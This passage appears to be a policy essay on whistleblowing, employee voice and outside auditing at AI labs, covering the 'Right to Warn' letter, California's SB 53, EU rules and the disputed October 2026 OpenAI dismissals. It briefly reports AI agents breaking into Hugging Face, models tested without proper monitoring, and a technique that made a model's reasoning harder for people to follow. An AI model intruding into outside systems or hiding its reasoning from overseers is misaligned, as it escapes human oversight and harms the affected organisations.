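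Unions are a stronger form of voice. In *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market*, Freeman (1980) used several large American surveys to compare union members with other workers. Unions also raise pay, but members quit less and stayed longer even when their pay was the same as other workers'. In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), Freeman and James Medoff estimated the reduction in quits at roughly a third to two-thirds, depending on the survey.

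Freeman attributed much of the difference to voice. If a union and an employer can't settle a grievance, their contract usually sends it to an outside arbitrator whose ruling binds both sides, whereas a suggestion box has no such process. But voice probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because unions also negotiate seniority rules that reward long service, and people who intend to stay may prefer unionised jobs.

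Freeman had also found that union members reported lower job satisfaction than other workers, although they quit less often. People who expect to stay have more reason to complain. A lab that treats frequent complaints as a sign of disloyalty could therefore be misjudging its most committed employees.

*When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (McClean, Burris and Detert, 2013) studied more than a hundred restaurants in one chain and compared how much employees spoke up with how many later left. Speaking up went with lower turnover where managers were open to change and had a say in the company's decisions, and with higher turnover where managers were unwilling or unable to change things. Employees who have complained and seen nothing happen can no longer hope that managers would fix the problem if they knew about it.

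An experiment in Indian garment factories complicates this conclusion. *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* (Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham, 2022) studied workers who had just received a disappointing pay rise. The researchers invited a random selection to give anonymous opinions on their jobs and supervisors. Those workers were less likely to quit in the following months, especially if they had been badly disappointed. The invitation alone had this effect, so voice can keep people for a while even without visible action. But this was a single survey, and a safety researcher who has already sent several warnings without effect is more like the restaurant staff with powerless managers.

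Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through internal hotlines. Hotline use one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.9% fewer major lawsuits and 20.4% smaller settlements over the next three years. The study didn't measure quitting, and good management could explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. Still, the results are a reason not to treat heavy hotline use as a sign of a company in trouble, since employees are more likely to use a hotline if they think somebody will respond.

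At OpenAI, a warning may have failed even though it reached the right people. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress cite *New York Times* reporting. According to that reporting, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The answer they got was that testing needed to be quick to keep the launches on schedule. Another hotline would not have helped, because the executives who heard the warning already had the power to act on it.

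### The "right to warn"

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter called "A Right to Warn". Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind researcher, according to VentureBeat. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter made four demands, which labs and lawmakers have met only in part.

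| Demand | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no threats to a leaver's shares | OpenAI had already released most former staff from such terms. Anthropic promised in 2024 not to use them to discourage safety concerns |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California requires an internal channel whose reports reach directors, and protects reports to government. No expert body has a formal role |
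| A culture of open criticism | Varies by lab and is hard to measure |
| No retaliation against people who go public after other channels have failed | EU law protects this under certain conditions. American law generally doesn't |

The letter did not describe any specific danger the signers had seen. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the lack of detail. Readers could hardly tell whether the labs were hiding something serious or the signers simply disagreed with them. The signers answered that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more, which was also why they wrote the letter.

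That summer, according to Whistleblowers Blog, anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a group of senators led by Brian Schatz asked about employee agreements that might stop people from going to regulators. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also asked how employees were using the safety hotline OpenAI had set up for them, and how the company followed up on their reports, CapEdge reported. The question about follow-up is the more important one if staff have a real voice only when the company acts on what they say.

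### Channels and laws in late 2026

| Channel or law | Who it covers | What for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy on raising concerns | Staff | Suspected breaches of law or policy and safety concerns, anonymously if they wish | No outsider can overrule the company's response |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 version) | Staff | Suspected breaches of that policy | Dangers that the policy permits |
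| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | Suspected breaches of law, reported to government or inside the company | Dangerous but legal conduct, and reports to the press or private groups |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of the act | Contractors, most other staff, lesser harms and private groups |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Office channel | People connected to a provider through work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Dangers that break no EU rule |
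| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, or failure to deal with a serious danger from AI | Nobody can rely on it until Congress passes it |

Both company policies give staff some way to take a complaint higher. Anthropic's 2024 version let staff report anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, and promised a way to reach the board if the complaint was about that executive. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees safety. But at both companies, people chosen by the company decide whether a complaint is justified.

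SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main law written for people who work on frontier models. It protects a "covered employee", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model that escapes control and injures somebody. Coxon, who helped train new models at Anthropic, might not have qualified. An engineer who trains models but isn't covered could easily be the first to notice a danger, but would have to rely on the general law or pass the information to a covered colleague.

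A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of damage. The employee may report the concern to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, to a manager or to a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the lab punishing them, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

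The largest developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and inform officers and directors every quarter. This ensures that somebody hears the warning, which was not guaranteed before. But this part of the law doesn't require directors to act on the report, so it meets only half of the condition the restaurant study suggests.

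In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time. An employee in San Francisco can use the channel, but would probably struggle to enforce a European right against an American employer.

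The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would fill several of the gaps. It would cover contractors and protect warnings about serious dangers even if the lab had broken no law. Congress has apparently not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

None of these American rules protects a report to an outside safety organisation. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that did and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A non-profit has no legal authority over a lab, and a stolen description of a model's design could help a rival or a hostile state. The argument for protecting such reports is that a state attorney general's office may not be able to judge a technical warning about a frontier model, while an organisation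 that evaluates models for a living can. The 2024 letter proposed including an independent expert body among the recipients for this reason. A law could authorise a few such bodies and require them to keep what they learn secret.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company did not say what the information was, but Nolan cites a *Bloomberg* report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

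Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had invited the outside evaluator METR and Redwood Research to examine its internal records, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. His job therefore required him to talk to outsiders about a matter that embarrassed his employer.

The leak inquiry seems to have started instead with an article The Information published on 1 September about a technique behind Astra that made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected that the three had passed details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a later *Wall Street Journal* report. The security team called them into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked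 to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats with Greenblatt reportedly had disappearing messages turned on.

#### The researchers' accounts

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to The Information or doing anything wrong in their contact with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or reducing auditors' access. They also wrote that "terminations such as ours" were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

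Each of them gave a separate account on X:

- **Korbak** wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and said that the company no longer trusted him. He was told verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said or when. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** wrote that in his exit call the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He said he never had, and called the stated reason a pretext. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
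- **Wang** wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said that the company had given her the access for recruiting work and that IT had not removed it when she asked. Her explanation accounts for the access, but the public reports don't establish what she opened or when.

#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also released a memo in which an unnamed research leader agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

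OpenAI had reason to worry about secrecy. That autumn, authorities arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Many companies would also dismiss someone for reading an executive's email without permission, whatever the person's views on safety.

#### What remains in dispute

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that it had invited METR in, or that Korbak's job involved talking to METR. People disagree about whether any of the three gave confidential information to someone who shouldn't have had it, and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals.

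OpenAI gave Wang a reason unrelated to METR, which fits the company's account. If it had only wanted a pretext to punish contact with evaluators, it could have given all three the same one. But its statements leave METR's role in the dismissals unclear. Korbak says his contact with METR was the only reason he heard. OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini without connecting the dismissals to METR, but it told NPR that the mishandling went "beyond" the METR work, which suggests that the work was part of its case for dismissing them.

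Both sides could also be partly right, since the three may have broken rules that other employees broke without losing their jobs. To check this, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI had treated people who made similar mistakes but had not criticised the company. The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side, because many people use them for privacy, and once they are gone they can't be used to prove what they contained.

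OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. It dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, although he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses his claim that managers had also reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. The safety executive whose dismissal became public in February 2026 had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Three disputed cases in under three years do not prove a policy of dismissing critics, since a company of this size will dismiss many people, and reporters are much more likely to hear about those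 who had criticised it.

#### What followed

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this was grounds for firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. Lawmakers in the minority can't force a company to answer, but these were the right questions for deciding between the two accounts.

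In November OpenAI began its pilot of embedded outside assessments, so it had not abandoned outside scrutiny as the three had feared it might. This does not show whether evaluators can now speak as freely with OpenAI's staff as they could with Korbak.

### How could anyone detect a chilling effect?

Even if the October dismissals were justified, they could have a chilling effect, where staff keep quiet because they fear punishment. If staff don't know which rule their colleagues broke, they can't tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious response is to avoid all of them. OpenAI may owe former employees some privacy, but it could still publish the rule and give invented examples of violations.

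So far, the evidence comes mainly from the three researchers, who had good contacts inside OpenAI but also an interest in making the claim. Wang wrote that colleagues were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the group. It is also uncertain whether the culture had been open until then. According to Fortune, Daniel Kokotajlo had already complained in 2024 of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

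The obvious test is to count warnings before and after the dismissals. But the number of warnings depends on two things:

$$\text{warnings} = \text{problems} \times \text{chance that someone reports a problem}$$

If warnings fall by half, staff may be afraid to report problems, or OpenAI may have fixed half of them. To tell which, investigators would need a separate list of problems, for example from automated monitors or outside auditors, and could then check what share of those problems staff had also reported.

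Even this might not give a clear answer quickly. Suppose auditors find 20 problems in the three months before the dismissals and 20 in the three months after, and staff had reported 12 of the first group and eight of the second. The reporting rate has fallen from 60% to 40%. But if the true rate had been 50% throughout, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 27% of the time. The lab would need more cases or other kinds of evidence.

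If the dismissals frightened people away from evaluators, the change should be largest among staff who worked with METR or on similar investigations, and small among those who never dealt with outsiders. A rise in the share of anonymous warnings would also suggest fear, especially if the total number of warnings stayed the same. An outside firm could ask staff whether they had recently decided against raising a concern, and why. The answers would be most useful if the firm had asked the same question before October.

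Resignations are a poor test of how dismissals affect the remaining staff. Sajjadiani and colleagues found that dismissals led to some further quits among shop workers, but frightened people may also stay and say nothing. California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals of covered employees' reports each year from 2027. There are no comparable figures from before the dismissals, so the first totals will be little help in judging whether one company has changed.

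### Speaking up without leaving

Staff can disagree in public and keep their jobs, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did after Coxon left Anthropic. Staff who stay keep their access to new models and can correct an inaccurate claim the next day. Their statements are also more credible in one respect than those of people who leave, because they still have a job to lose. But speaking out this way depends on the employer tolerating it. Hubinger and Marks both led teams, and a junior researcher might not feel as safe.

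Employees who speak out in large groups have some protection. More than 1,300 employees of AI labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for ways to slow the automation of AI research, and no company could easily have fired all its signers. But such a letter has to be general enough for everyone to sign. A warning that a particular test was inadequate may come from only two people, and managers can identify them at once even if the warning is anonymous.

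Embedded auditors work inside a lab but are employed by another organisation. The lab can't end their careers or cancel their shares and, if their agreement allows it, they can publish findings that an employee would have to keep secret. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this independence matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

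AI evaluators are closer to the old system in Gujarat, because labs still choose them and decide what they may see. METR and Redwood had six days of access after the Hugging Face incident, and METR itself called the investigation brief. In September, Rep. Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation, according to his office. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, from Sen. Blumenthal's office, raised similar worries about reported steps to limit independent accountability. Auditors who are too critical risk losing future access, whereas employees risk losing their jobs.

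Anthropic said in September 2026 that it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices, and Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who stay longer should learn which records to ask for, but they also have more time to become friends with the people they assess. The American nuclear regulator, which has long stationed inspectors at power plants, moves them to other sites after some years to prevent such friendships.

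Auditors can't fully replace staff who speak up, because they need those staff to tell them where to look. An auditor who arrives for a few weeks doesn't know that a test gave a strange result in March or that an engineer objected to a launch. If employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to an auditor, the auditor will find less, however good the formal access is.

A written agreement could make those conversations safer for everyone. The lab would list the subjects that any employee may discuss with the auditor, provide a secure system for discussing them, and promise not to punish anyone for what they say about them there. An independent party could keep the messages and open them only in a dispute, so that staff could speak frankly without their managers reading the messages. If OpenAI had used such a system with METR, the record would probably have shown whether Korbak had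 gone beyond his job.

Nobody knows yet whether embedded auditors help a lab keep its safety staff. They might help if researchers can go to an auditor when a manager ignores their warning, and the board has to respond to what the auditor finds. They might also make leaving easier, because each auditor a researcher gets to know is a contact at another possible employer.
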